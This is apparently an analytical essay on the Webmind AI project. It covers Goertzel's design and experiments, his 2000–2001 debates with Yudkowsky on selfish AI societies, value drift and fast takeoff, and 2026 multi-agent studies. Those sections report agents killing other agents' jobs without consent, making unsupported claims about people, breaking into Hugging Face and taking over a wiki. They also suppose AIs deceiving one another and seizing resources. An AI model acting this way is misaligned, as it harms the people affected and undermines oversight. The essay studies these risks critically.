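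The hypotheses about the dual network leave a mind's values open. The quantities v, w and x measure how much pattern and control there is, whatever the patterns are about. If the Psynet Hypothesis is true, every human being already has a dual network, including cruel people. Similarly, even if the basin for language were so wide that every child learned to speak, that would not determine which language a child speaks or whether she tells the truth. Goertzel later used the dual network in his dispute with Yudkowsky over a fixed supergoal, but the structure alone favors no particular goal.

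## What Webmind's software and experiments tested

Nobody had shown that a dual network would form by itself, so Webmind's builders had to decide how much of one to write into the program. The amount they wrote by hand is a practical measure of how much they trusted self-organization, and on the whole they trusted it less as the project went on.

### The route Webmind took

In 1997, Goertzel described a static route, in which the dual network is built in, and a dynamic route, in which it has to arise on its own. His 1994 program took the dynamic route. *WebMind*, a company paper from about 1998, describes the method as a "primordial soup" of processes that transform one another and receive extra computing resources for succeeding at practical tasks. Goertzel wrote in the paper that the method had "failed miserably". He thought it combined three things that are separate in biology: the evolution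 of a species, the growth of an embryo and the learning of an individual. A newborn child's brain already has some of the structure of a mind, and he concluded that an AI program needs the same.

Ben Goertzel set a rule for what Webmind's engineers could build in. They would write the routines that turn raw input into patterns and supply a vocabulary of magician types. Anything else they built in had to be a shortcut to something the program could have learned in a "non-absurd" time. *Webmind's Digital Environment*, an unpublished manuscript by Goertzel and his father, called this a "middle way" of programming only as much as necessary and leaving "the rest to evolution and learning".

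The compromise moved towards the static end in 1999, when the team shifted its effort from the framework in which magicians interact to the specialized magicians themselves. Language is the clearest case. Goertzel recalled, without giving figures, that they had tried to get the program to learn language just by extracting patterns from texts. This did not work very well, so they turned to databases of rules that linguists had written. He had once compared a language to an attractor, and on that comparison Webmind seems to have started outside the range of states from which it could reach the attractor, although a poor learning method would have produced the same result.

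Webmind's programmers supplied one type of link suited to a hierarchy and another suited to a web of associations. So if a dual network had appeared, it would have been weak evidence that one forms from an arbitrary starting state.

### Nodes, links, stimuli and wanderers

Webmind had four general kinds of magician:

- Nodes represent whole things, such as a text, a series of prices, a concept or a procedure.
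- Links represent relationships between nodes, such as similarity or inheritance (a cat is an animal).
- Stimuli spread attention among nodes and links.
- Wanderers move from node to node and build new links.

By 2001 Webmind had about 100 types of node and a dozen types of link. Each node type was a template in the Java programming language, and Goertzel and Goertzel stressed that programmers write such templates. A running Webmind could create millions of nodes, but it presumably could not create a new type until it learned to rewrite its own code.

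Several processes worked on this network at once, as Goertzel explained in his overview of 2001:

1. Activation spreads along the links, which is the program's version of Peirce's law of mind.
2. Importance updating gives each node or link a score, based on its activation, the usefulness of recent work on it and other factors. The score determines its share of processor time.
3. Wanderers pick pairs of nodes, compare the links they already have and add new ones. If "robin" and "sparrow" both have links to "wings" and "nest", a wanderer might connect them with a similarity link.
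4. Reasoning picks important nodes that it has not worked on lately and looks for logical relations between them.
5. Other processes merge nodes, split them, or join several links into a new node by a logical formula.
6. Unimportant nodes and links disappear to make room.

Pei Wang's influence is strongest in Webmind's reasoning, which used rules from his system for drawing uncertain conclusions. Goertzel's team designed a language for feeding facts to the program, in which the statement that John gives Mary a book comes with the numbers 1.0 and 0.9. In Wang's system, such a pair represents how far the evidence favors a statement and how much confidence the evidence deserves.

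The design also included a database of every node and link the program had ever held, and items could return from it to active use. Forgetting was therefore less permanent than in the psynet model. To remove a harmful concept for good, a supervisor would have had to delete it from both the active network and the database.

### One news report

The company's market forecasts show how the parts worked together. Suppose the program receives a day's financial news and has to forecast the Dow Jones index. According to Goertzel, it went through these steps:

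1. The report becomes a node in a series with the reports of earlier days. Another node holds the past values of the Dow.
2. The program sorts the words into categories and turns the sentences into nodes and links. These enter its short-term memory and then the main network.
3. An agent attached to both the news and the Dow searches for a concept whose relevance to a day's news helps to predict the market. One such concept was, roughly, trouble at Asian banks.
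4. The agent writes down how relevant the concept was on each day. This series of numbers is a "text indicator".
5. A genetic algorithm, a method that imitates natural selection, breeds trading rules from text indicators and ordinary numerical ones, such as moving averages.

The same paper reports the first tests on daily data, with and without the text indicators. The profits come from a year of simulated trading.

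| Market | Direction correct without text | With text | Yearly profit without text | With text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones | 63.5% | 90.0% | 63.8% | 172.3% |
| Eurodollar futures | 53.5% | 81.3% | 22.9% | 134.4% |
| Yen futures | 59.0% | 83.3% | 35.4% | 118.3% |
| US Treasury bond futures | 53.7% | 68.2% | 7.8% | 95.8% |
| Cocoa futures | 60.9% | 82.5% | 19.9% | 30.6% |

These figures are hard to believe. Goertzel did not give the number of days behind the percentages, mention trading costs or say whether the program had already learned from the days it was tested on. If 1,000 meaningless concepts are compared with 20 days of rises and falls, the best will probably match at least 17 days by luck. Such luck is much rarer for a single concept in a longer test, but a program that breeds rules from many indicators has far more chances to fit the past. Predicting the Dow's direction correctly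 nine days in ten would also have made someone very rich quickly, yet the company struggled to sell the forecasts.

Even if the figures are right, they provide little evidence about emergence, because the numerical analysis ran on separate software. Goertzel wrote that a simpler system was enough for the forecasts, without the overhead or the "full emergent intelligence" of the AI Engine, and the company made that system into a product. The company's best published results therefore came from a task that did not need the psynet model.

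The team also tried using the forecasting software to pick out the best messages on financial discussion boards, and this "worked pretty badly". A hundred messages complaining about Microsoft may help predict its share price, but nobody wants to read them. The software was selecting messages that helped it forecast prices rather than ones people wanted to read, a small example of how hard it is to give a program the right goal.

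### Where a builder could steer

The AI Engine started with three basic goals: to make users happy, to keep its memory use away from the danger level, and to create new information. A goal-formation process then derived subgoals and supergoals from the goals it had. Goertzel did not publish the rules for this. Deleting old news might be a subgoal of saving memory, and making people in general happy might be a supergoal of making users happy. A supergoal here is a broader goal that the program may derive as it runs, whereas Yudkowsky used the word for an ultimate goal.

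The program acted by picking important goals and running the procedures, called schemas, that seemed likely to serve them in the current situation. Schemas that helped received credit. When an important goal remained unmet, schema learning tried to produce better schemas. It assembled random ones from components that had worked for similar goals, crossed and mutated the most effective ones, and used reasoning to estimate how well each would do.

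Baby Webmind, an interface through which people were to teach the program by chatting with it while it worked on files, introduced feelings. The program's "Number One goal" was to be happy, and a single node held its happiness as a number. The number rose when the people it dealt with were happy, when it discovered something interesting, and when somebody pressed a reward button. The interface also had a punishment button. Goertzel gave no weights for the three sources of happiness. If they counted equally, a program that made many discoveries and got an unhappy user to keep pressing the reward button could still reach two-thirds of its maximum happiness.

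Goertzel expected to redefine happiness by hand as the program matured, much as the sources of human happiness have evolved to change with age. He planned to automate this eventually, once many Webminds were learning from many people and from one another, so the builders' most direct control over the program's goals was meant to be temporary.

| | Builders could set | Left to the program |
|---|---|---|
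| Goals | The three basic goals | Subgoals, supergoals and the importance of each at any moment |
| Happiness | What raises or lowers it | How to obtain it |
| Concepts | Types of node and link, and some facts | Most nodes and links, and so what "user" or "happy" came to mean |
| Actions | Basic file operations and some schemas | New schemas |
| Settings | Starting values | Later adjustments, planned for version 1.0 |

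Goertzel's overview mentions no special protection for the three basic goals. If they competed for importance like other nodes, a derived goal that often proved useful could have taken attention away from the goal it was meant to serve.

Builders could also have checked on the program in some ways. It kept a complete record of its perceptions and actions, which would help them reconstruct what it had done, though not necessarily why. The interface displayed the importance of some of its feelings, but Goertzel warned that this was not the essence of those feelings, which he thought were spread across the whole network.

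### Experiments with artificial evolution

Goertzel ran his most fully reported experiments before the company existed, and described them in *From Complexity to Creativity*. They relied mainly on the genetic algorithm, which Webmind later used to breed schemas and trading rules. The algorithm starts with a population of candidate answers, each coded as a string of digits. In every generation, the better answers are more likely to become parents. Crossover makes a child from parts of two parents, and mutation changes a few digits at random.

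One part of the work was mathematical. Treating the population as infinitely large, Goertzel derived a rough measure of how widely the algorithm searches in each generation:

breadth = c · (A₁ · A₂ · … · Aₖ) / (average fitness)ᵏ

Here k is the number of possible strings, the A's are their fitnesses and c is a constant. There are eight possible strings of three binary digits, so if the average fitness doubles, the breadth falls by a factor of 2⁸, or 256. The search narrows as the population improves, and Goertzel compared this with the way people learn a skill fast at first and then slowly. Selection has the same effect without crossover. With two possible strings, one round of selection alone gives A₁A₂ / (average fitness)², which is the same formula with k = 2. The result is therefore no reason to think that minds use crossover, although Goertzel credited crossover for the pattern and took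 it as a suggestive sign that minds need something similar.

One group of experiments searched for values of the twelve constants in a formula that would make it draw a strange attractor. Random guesses succeeded 1 or 2 percent of the time. With an ordinary genetic algorithm, one successful answer and its near copies took over the population. In 50 runs with populations of 2,000, it took an average of 320 generations for 90 percent of the population to converge on a single answer, and the answer was different every time. An observer could have predicted that the population would become uniform, but not which answer would dominate. That fits Goertzel's belief that complex systems are predictable in structure but not in detail. If the same held for a mind's values, people would be unable to predict the part they care about, which is what those values would be.

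He then tried a version that starts with good answers and throws out every failed child immediately. In ten runs of 300 generations with 25 answers each, about 30 percent of the children succeeded. (Later in the chapter he put the comparable figure at 15 to 16 percent, without explaining the difference.) When he stopped successful children from replacing older members, the rate fell to about 7 percent. He concluded that the population had moved into groups whose members tend to produce one another, and he likened these groups to human belief systems. He measured only the success rate, so his conclusion about the groups is a plausible guess.

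The algorithm did much worse on harder problems. Two researchers working under Goertzel in Las Vegas used it to search for the formulas behind known fractals, shapes that repeat at smaller and smaller scales. For a simple fractal on a line, which takes five numbers to specify, 20 runs with populations of 300 reached an average best score of 0.858 out of 1. The Sierpinski triangle, a simple fractal in two dimensions, takes 20 numbers. Populations of 500 and 1,000 never scored above 0.4 on it, even after 96 hours of computing. On a more powerful machine with a population of 10,000, only 8 trials in 100 passed 0.5 and 2 passed 0.8.

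Useful schemas would presumably have been far more complicated than a triangle. Schema learning turned out to use more computing power than any other part of Webmind, and the company hoped to distribute the work over the Internet to thousands or even millions of PCs.

Goertzel also used an evolutionary algorithm to compose melodies. He scored a tune by how far it set up expectations and then fulfilled them in a surprising way. The algorithm raised the average score of long melodies from about 0.26 to between 0.35 and 0.40, and it eliminated many that just repeated one note. But he admitted that the score did not reliably separate interesting tunes from boring ones, and his favorite came from a random search. Selecting more effectively for high scores would therefore not have helped much.

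### The Simple Evolving Ecology model

None of these trials tested the dual network. The closest Goertzel came was the Simple Evolving Ecology model, or SEE, which he was programming with the mathematician Matthew Iklé when he wrote the book. SEE is a grid of cells, each with its own population of binary strings. The strings evolve by a genetic algorithm and can migrate to neighboring cells. A string's fitness is a weighted average:

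fitness = c · (fit with the cell's conditions) + (1 − c) · (fit with the other strings nearby)

The second term is the "ecology", which Goertzel thought gave the model a chance of producing the main structures of a mind. In most of the early runs he set it to zero. The populations then settled into fixed states, and a tiny change at the start could send much of the population to a different cell. When he switched the term on, he saw everything from fixed states to "total, unbridled chaos".

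His most striking result was that neighboring cells came to hold similar strings, which he regarded as a primitive web of associations. He attributed this to migrants surviving better among strings like themselves. That may be true, but migration makes neighbors alike even when fitness has no effect. If two cells swap a tenth of their members every generation, the difference between them shrinks by a fifth each generation and by about nine-tenths over ten generations.

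Goertzel had also hoped to see a hierarchy, with small blocks of cells nested inside larger ones. None appeared until he built one into the migration rates, for example by dividing a 32-by-32 grid of cells into four blocks with little migration between them, then dividing each block again. The hierarchy then preserved itself. In the terms of his hypotheses, this suggests that the structure can last once it exists but has a narrow basin of attraction. He nevertheless wrote that primitive versions of the dual network had "come out of" the model. He published no run counts or measurements for SEE and called for further experiments to confirm the results.

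### Hundreds of settings

In 2001, Goertzel answered several complaints about Webmind. Some people found the design "too symbolic" and wanted something closer to a neural network, or to the simple self-modifying systems in his own books. He sympathized, but replied that Webmind could do anything a less symbolic system could. Its schemas could form networks of logical operations such as AND and OR. These networks learn and evolve much as neural networks do, and he saw no substantial difference between the operations and artificial neurons.

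He was right about what such networks can represent, but being able to represent something doesn't make it easy to learn. A small change to one connection in a neural network usually changes its output only a little, so it can be trained through many slight improvements. By contrast, replacing AND with OR changes the output for two of the four possible inputs.

Another complaint was that Webmind had too many parameters, the numerical settings that control how a program behaves. Goertzel conceded that this was "a bit of a worry". The system had hundreds, governing such things as how speculative its reasoning was and how machines shared their work. His answer was to tune each module separately. He reported that the values that worked best in isolation were generally at least acceptable in the whole system, and could serve as starting points for further adjustment. He did not say which modules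 the team had tested, how many trials they had run or what counted as acceptable.

Tuning modules separately is attractive because it takes far fewer trials. If a system has ten modules with five parameters each, and every parameter has three possible values, tuning the modules separately takes at most 2,430 trials. Trying every combination for the whole system would take about 7 × 10²³.

But tuning the modules separately works only if they do not affect one another much, and the psynet model implies that they do. In the same article, Goertzel wrote that the best way to build one aspect of mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of an integrated system. Either interaction mattered less than his theory claimed, or separate tuning was not good enough and the parameter problem remained unsolved.

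### Version 0.5 and the tests that never ran

At the start of 2001, the team finished version 0.5 of the AI Engine, the first version with all the modules. Goertzel described the modules as "working together sensibly" across many machines, with millions of nodes and billions of links. In his other account from that month, he said the program was too inefficient for the team to test all its processes in realistic situations or "in interesting combinations", where intelligence was supposed to emerge. The team also had not got Baby Webmind's experience-based language learning to work.

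One of the Brazilian engineers had just rewritten the most critical parts of the thought process in about 5,000 lines of C. The whole Java system had over 750,000 lines. Goertzel expected the redesign to make the engine several orders of magnitude faster, but the company closed before anyone could test whether a faster engine would be intelligent.

The unfinished program's failures can't refute the psynet model, because Webmind's builders were debugging and tuning at the same time. When the program did something stupid, they often could not tell a programming error from a bad setting, let alone from a flaw in the theory. Even if Webmind had learned to hold a good conversation, Wang's logic and the linguists' rules would have deserved some of the credit. To isolate the theory's contribution, the team would have needed to compare the full program with a version that lacked some feature essential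 to the model, such as the match between hierarchy and associations, and there is no record that they did.

The theory left so much of the design open that two teams could have followed it faithfully and still built programs with different goals, ways of reasoning and weak points. The engineers' choices would therefore have mattered at least as much for safety as the theory.

Goertzel proposed one direct test of self-production, which was to remove an abstract category from a running Webmind and see whether the program regenerated something similar. He hypothesized that it would, but he seems never to have published a result. Regeneration would have supported the theory. It would also have suggested that deleting a Webmind's bad ideas might not make it safer, since the program could regenerate them.

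## What Goertzel wrote about dangerous AI while Webmind was running

Goertzel wrote about what a society of Webminds might do to people while his engineers were still debugging the AI Engine. On 1 October 2000, six months before the company closed, he replied to someone on SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity, who had asked whether he worried about runaway AI or about what people might do with it. He said he had no "~big~ concerns" about an AI turning evil for reasons of its own, but he did worry about evil humans using AI in evil ways. Four months later he guessed that AI systems would lose interest in humans, no matter how friendly their builders had made them.

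### An AI without predators

In October, Goertzel was calm about such systems because of how they would develop. He argued that animals are aggressive because killing rivals or leading the pack helped their ancestors to survive. AI systems on the Internet would have no predators or prey and would do well by being "as useful as possible to their human masters", so they would have no inbuilt urge to attack anyone.

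This is a good answer to films in which computers hate people. Yudkowsky (2001) agreed on this point, and devoted a section of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* to the claim that selfishness is an evolved trait. But a machine can do harm without aggression, as in Minsky's example from the same month of an AI that kills everyone to finish a proof.

A Webmind that helped its owner cheat other traders would be useful to that owner, who would keep it running and perhaps buy more. Selection for usefulness favors whatever traits owners pay for, so Goertzel's worry about evil humans can't be separated from the question of what AI systems will want.

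Goertzel acknowledged a limit to this argument, writing that he did not know what "weird AI psychology" would emerge once AI systems were no longer mainly servants. His reassurance therefore applies only to the period when people are still in charge and least need it.

### Compassionate Webminds and a selfish one

He sent an excerpt from *Creating Internet Intelligence*, then unpublished, with the message. Some of it came out of long discussions of Webmind morality on the company's internal mailing list. In the excerpt he asked how likely it was that Webminds would spend their days exchanging encrypted messages about how to make the human race obsolete sooner. He said he didn't know. His intuition was that things would turn out well, but he was unsure how far he could trust the intuition of his "little human brain".

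Goertzel expected Webminds to be autonomous and to pursue their own happiness. Builders would make a Webmind compassionate by programming its happiness to rise whenever it sensed that those it dealt with were happy. Compassionate Webminds would give one another their best answers and lend one another resources. But if compassion were their only motive, they would become "a community of morons", babbling in mutual support. To prevent this, they would also get happiness from creating patterns and satisfying users, and would pay one another for intelligent answers.

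Goertzel thought this mixture would make the whole community more intelligent. He admitted that nobody had yet built a large network of Webminds, but wrote that simulations had "borne out this intuition". He did not describe the simulations and seems never to have published them, so they give his view little support.

Then he asked what would happen if somebody released a selfish Webmind into the community. His argument is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. He gave no figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose that whenever two Webminds meet, each can do the other a favor that takes 1 unit of the giver's computing time and saves the receiver 3. Compassionate Webminds always do the favor and selfish ones never do. The table gives the gain of the Webmind named on the left.

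| | Meets a compassionate Webmind | Meets a selfish Webmind |
|---|---|---|
| Compassionate | 2 | −1 |
| Selfish | 3 | 0 |

Each member gains 2 per meeting if everyone is compassionate and nothing if everyone is selfish, which agrees with Goertzel's view that a compassionate society works better. But a selfish Webmind gains 1 unit more than a compassionate one would, whoever it meets. A lone selfish Webmind in a compassionate community gains 3 per meeting and can, as Goertzel put it, "make itself king".

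The compassionate Webminds would not necessarily want to change. If one of them values another's gain at more than a third of its own, helping makes it happier even when it gets nothing back. The pressure would come from people who saw selfish Webminds achieving more and released more of them. Goertzel concluded that the compassionate society would dissolve.

Goertzel considered two remedies for selfish Webminds. One, which he called "benevolent fascism", was a global authority that would allow only compassionate Webminds onto the Net. He thought it would never work, because the Net was too disorganized and nobody owned it. The other was ostracism, in which compassionate Webminds would refuse to deal with selfish ones. They would have to recognize selfishness from the outside, and they would make mistakes.

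Suppose compassionate Webminds spot and refuse a selfish one half the time, and wrongly refuse each other 10 percent of the time. In a community that is almost entirely compassionate, a selfish Webmind now averages 1.5 per meeting. Two compassionate ones gain only if neither refuses the other, so they average 0.9 × 0.9 × 2, or 1.62, and ostracism narrowly works. If selfish Webminds learn to pass the test 60 percent of the time, they average 1.8 and again do better than the compassionate ones.

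Goertzel expected this sort of arms race, and compared it with the way people deceive one another by facial expression and tone of voice. He also expected some perfectly compassionate Webminds to look selfish by accident. In the example, a Webmind that everybody always refuses gains nothing, so it does worse than a selfish one that gets caught half the time. He wrote that this was familiar to him from five miserable years in middle school and high school.

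Ostracism is also vulnerable to free riding. Goertzel said that compassionate Webminds would have to refuse to deal with selfish ones even when a deal would benefit them in the short term. A Webmind that quietly kept trading while others refused would then do better than those that followed the rule, so selfishness would again be an advantage.

Outcasts might also form a rival community with its own standard of goodness. Goertzel wondered whether each side might then try to wipe out the other "in the name of goodness", but he doubted it because Webminds would be able to adapt much faster than people. In a decade or so, they might be rewriting their own code. If violent instincts clashed with the needs of society, as Freud thought they did in humans, Webminds would simply "rewire themselves to be less violent". Goertzel did not think more intelligence would help prevent such conflict, because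 cleverer minds are better both at detecting selfishness and at hiding it.

This is the least convincing step in the excerpt. A mind that can remove its violence can also remove its compassion, and in the table compassion is the trait that has a disadvantage. The excerpt also weakens the argument about predators. Goertzel predicted that Webminds would have offspring, that those that looked after their young would have more successful offspring, and that an instinct for parental care would therefore evolve. If evolution can give Webminds a kind instinct that nobody programmed, it can also give them a selfish one, even without predators.

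Brian Atkins, director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked, forwarded Goertzel's message to Eugene Leitl, who had been arguing for a temporary halt to AI research. Leitl had already asked the institute to reconsider its project, especially if it planned to use evolutionary algorithms. Atkins answered that the institute had no plans to use these algorithms, which Webmind did use to breed its schemas.

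### The indifference attractor

Goertzel and Yudkowsky had exchanged comments on Friendly AI by late October, but they put off a fuller discussion until each had read more of the other's design. They resumed in January, and Goertzel (2001) posted his side on his blog, *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*.

On 24 January Goertzel answered someone who had asked whether his AI might lose interest in humans. "Well, sure. Potentially," he wrote, adding that he sometimes lost interest in humans himself. The questioner objected that this meant the end of the human race. Goertzel replied that the arrival of humans had not wiped out other primates. This offers little reassurance, since many of those primates now survive only where people leave them some forest.

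Goertzel wrote that he most valued humanity's intelligence, love, compassion and creativity, and that none of these was tied to the human form. He thought AI could make human life happier, but accepted that it could also make life worse, or cause humanity to dwindle and give way to something "generally accepted as 'better'". Somebody with these values has less to fear from an indifferent AI than most people do, which may be why he wrote about the prospect so calmly.

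Four days later he posted two letters to Yudkowsky. In the first he accepted that AIs would probably be much healthier mentally than humans, because they would not have to fight for mates and could understand their own motives and remove what they disliked. But he found the argument that they would stay friendly weaker. Even if people explicitly programmed the first AIs to be warm towards humans, indifference might eventually become "an inexorable attractor".

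His first reason was that AIs can copy themselves without limit while computing resources are finite, so those with more initiative and motivation will be more likely to survive. His second came from his experience with genetic algorithms, where a population's starting point made little difference because it ended up in whichever basin of attraction was large. If friendliness to humans had a smaller basin than indifference, random change would soon move AIs from friendliness to indifference.

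Yudkowsky asked what forces would create such an attractor. He guessed that Goertzel was imagining AIs that killed and devoured one another, with humans eaten early on. He pointed out that evolution requires imperfect copying. He asked why a Friendly AI would want to copy itself, why it would let its friendliness change in the copies, and why it would allow cutthroat competition. He argued that if it could foresee those results, it would avoid copying itself.

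Goertzel answered that he had a less violent scenario in mind. He expected most AIs to find other AIs more interesting than humans, just as most humans find other humans more interesting than computers or animals. AIs would want to succeed in their own social network. They would compete for resources because their owners competed, or just because they disagreed about how best to reach a shared goal. Imperfect copies would arise because an AI that wanted to improve itself would first test any change it was unsure about on a clone. Through all this, friendliness to humans might sink to "number 5,347 on their priority list".

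Goertzel's evidence from genetic algorithms was weaker than he suggested. In his published runs, every population converged on a single answer, but that answer differed from run to run, and friendliness could vary in the same way.

Builders can also choose a starting point inside a small basin, so much of the outcome depends on how often something pushes the system out of it. Suppose that in each generation 2 percent of friendly AIs have indifferent successors, and 0.5 percent of indifferent ones have friendly successors. In the long run only 20 percent will be friendly, whatever the initial mix. If all of them are friendly at first, 27 percent still are after 99 generations.

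Yudkowsky suggested using deliberate selection to make the first self-copying AIs friendly enough to ensure that their offspring were friendly too. If such care cut the loss of friendliness from 2 percent to 0.02 percent per generation, 98 percent of AIs would still be friendly after 99 generations. But if indifferent AIs also left 10 percent more copies in each generation, because they devote no resources to people, the friendly share would fall to about 11 percent even with this care. With these numbers, competition does far more damage than drift, so Yudkowsky was right to ask who would allow competition. Goertzel's best answer was that AIs would belong to rival businesses from the start, so nobody could forbid it.

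Goertzel strongly suspected that the first AIs able to copy themselves without human help would be as friendly as Yudkowsky wanted. He "sort of" doubted that this would still be true of the 99th generation.

This is gloomier than what he had written in October, but it doesn't flatly contradict it, since he had left open what would happen after AIs stopped being servants. His view of adaptability changed most. In October he treated digital minds' ability to change themselves as their saving grace, but by January he saw it as the source of the altered copies in which friendliness could fade.

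The compassion rule from the October excerpt tied a Webmind's happiness to the happiness of those it dealt with. This could lead to indifference toward people even if the AI's goals never changed. If nine in ten of those it dealt with were people at first and one in a hundred later, people's share of its concern would shrink too.

Goertzel expected AIs to seek as many resources as they could get, though he stressed that he did not expect a goal of killing humans to emerge. Even without that goal, an AI that seeks every available processor and doesn't care about people has no reason to leave people's processors alone.

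### Years or hours

In his April 2001 overview of the AI Engine, Goertzel described how he thought a machine would become superhuman. People would first teach a fairly intelligent program about programming languages and algorithms. The program would then practice on simple programs, and it would start to improve itself only after gaining real experience as an engineer. From that point he expected the rise to superhuman intelligence to take "a few years, not minutes".

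Goertzel based this partly on what his team had found hard. To rewrite its own code, Webmind would have to use schema learning, which already took more computation than anything else it did, and the AI Engine was itself an enormous schema. In the same passage, written in a month when he was looking for investors, he summarized Yudkowsky's idea of Friendly AI but did not repeat his own warning about indifference.

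In October, Yudkowsky had noticed that Goertzel seemed to be thinking of an AI that grew slowly within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to convince him that a very fast rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he explained overdesign using the example of a toll bridge. A cautious revenue forecaster assumes half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. For AI, he thought the engineer's caution meant planning for a rise to superintelligence within weeks or hours. He also considered a very fast rise the most likely case.

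Speed mattered to him because rapid improvement removes the usual safeguards. An AI that improves slowly has to cooperate with people to succeed, and somebody can switch off the first version if it goes wrong. One that improves in hours might acquire advanced nanotechnology and no longer need anyone's cooperation, so its builders would have to avoid every unrecoverable mistake on the first try. Speed also determines how long people would have to notice friendliness fading over Goertzel's 99 generations, which would take about eight years at a month each or about four days at an hour each.

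A slow rise has its own danger, because it leaves time for many AIs to appear and compete. Yudkowsky thought that evolving populations of AIs would make friendliness substantially harder to achieve, and that a cautious designer should assume that a single unfriendly AI among millions could do severe damage. But he expected one AI to pull far ahead of the rest. So the two men largely agreed that a society of competing AIs would be hard to keep friendly, but disagreed about whether one would form. Goertzel still called the book the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

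### Teams of agents in 2026

Nobody built a society of Webminds, but researchers now run teams of agents based on large language models. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model from Anthropic, and none had a selfish goal.

In one task the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 per treatment and $500 per discharge, the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient.

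With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for those of single agents, or 16 to 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

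The sepsis teams failed mostly through diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own part of the work, and teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice the harm or try to fix it. These three behaviors statistically account for 84 percent of the gap, though the connection was much weaker on the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety and adding a written safety specification worked best.

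Goertzel's forecast did not allow for this kind of failure. In his account, a well-meaning community goes wrong because a selfish member joins it, but these teams had no selfish member. The result still fits the psynet model's emphasis on interactions over individual parts.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied a system closer to a Webmind society, because each agent served a different person. In one setting, agents working for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams completed work worth 30 percent of the best possible total with Claude Opus 5 and 12 percent with Claude Sonnet 5. A single agent serving everybody reached 64 percent with Opus 5 and 32 percent with Sonnet 5.

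Much of the trouble was passivity. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all dropped from 66 percent in teams of 4 to 10 percent in teams of 16. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models also showed something like selfishness, killing or shrinking other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Such runs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without interference, presumably because stopping a minor job freed resources for an important one. Opus 5 agents never did this, yet their teams still achieved less than half of what a single agent did, so restraint towards other agents was clearly not enough. Because each team ran on a single model, these runs can't show whether one selfish agent could take over a considerate team.

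In another setting, where assistants arranged group meals and trips, Claude agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the team runs. Goertzel had predicted that Webminds would learn to fool one another, but an unsupported claim may be a mistake rather than an attempt to deceive. Claude Opus 5, which judged the claims, was also one of the two models that had made them.

The experiments also bear on the central authority that Goertzel dismissed. In the computing setting, adding a team leader raised scores at every team size. For group meals and trips, letting only a leader place the final order made almost no difference, but forcing agents to read their messages first helped a lot. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a leader is not always available in systems that arise on their own, which is similar to Goertzel's point that nobody owns the Net.

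Goertzel expected Webminds to clone themselves, and near-identical agents can interfere with one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents divided their requests between a service that could do six jobs and one that could do two. With two of the models tested, groups did markedly worse when all nine agents received the same number as an input than when each received a different number.

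None of these experiments tests the indifference attractor, because the agents had no offspring and the runs were short. Two incidents in 2026, which Paliskara and colleagues mention, were a harder test of the argument about predators, outside the laboratory. In one, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, a group took over a public wiki. These agents had not grown up among predators either, and those that broke into Hugging Face were working together on a security task.

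## The 2002 dispute over whether an AI's values can be fixed

After Webmind closed, Goertzel and part of its team started a new system, Novamente. His side of the 2002 dispute over Friendly AI concerns Novamente, so it shows how one of Webmind's builders reasoned about values, but not how Webmind itself handled them. A year earlier he had worried mainly that competition might make indifference to people an attractor in a society of AIs. Now he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a single AI that repeatedly rewrites itself would keep the values it started with.

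### A goal that the AI can correct

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky made Friendliness the AI's only supergoal, so everything else has value only as a means to it. Suppose preventing a flood is worth 100 units, and learning more about rivers raises the chance of preventing it by 30 percentage points. Learning about rivers is then worth 30 units, but it loses that value if someone else prevents the flood first.

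The AI likewise wants to become more intelligent only because a more intelligent Friendly AI could do more good. Yudkowsky accepted that a self-modifying AI could rewrite its goals and that nobody could force it not to. He expected it to choose not to, because it would judge the change by its present goals, and an unfriendly successor would serve those badly. In December 2002, another member of the SL4 list used a similar argument for a different design, writing that no sane mother would alter her brain to stop loving her children. The comparison covers only deliberate changes. Goertzel's worry was closer to the way people change over the years without choosing to.

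Yudkowsky's working definition of Friendliness was to avoid causing involuntary pain, death or alteration, and to help sentient beings get what they ask for. He expected programmers to get some of this wrong, so he devoted much of his design to correcting mistakes. In one of his examples, a programmer tells a young AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The programmer protests that he meant something else, but if the goal is correct by definition, the AI has no reason to listen, because changing the goal would lead to fewer copies.

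Yudkowsky's solution was for the AI to treat its idea of Friendliness as an estimate of something outside itself. If an AI changed its concept of the sky from blue to green, the sky would stay blue. Its concept of Friendliness could likewise be wrong, and what the programmers say is evidence about what is Friendly. In his worked example, the AI starts out 90 percent sure that an action is Friendly. If a programmer types that the action is Friendly, the figure rises to 99.86 percent. If she types that it is unfriendly, the figure falls to 0.1 percent. If she says nothing, the figure rises from 90 to 95.24 percent, because programmers are more likely to comment on bad actions than on good ones.

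The uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to keep asking questions. If a plan has a 90 percent chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and that description has a 90 percent chance of being right, Yudkowsky put the chance that the plan is Friendly at 81 percent. More information could raise that figure. In time the AI would also consider what the programmers meant by their words. When a programmer types "Fierndly" and then corrects herself, the AI can learn to go by what she meant rather than what she typed. It would also treat its own code as evidence of what the programmers thought was a good idea. Yudkowsky concluded that such an AI could handle any moral problem that a human being could, but he called this conclusion very tentative.

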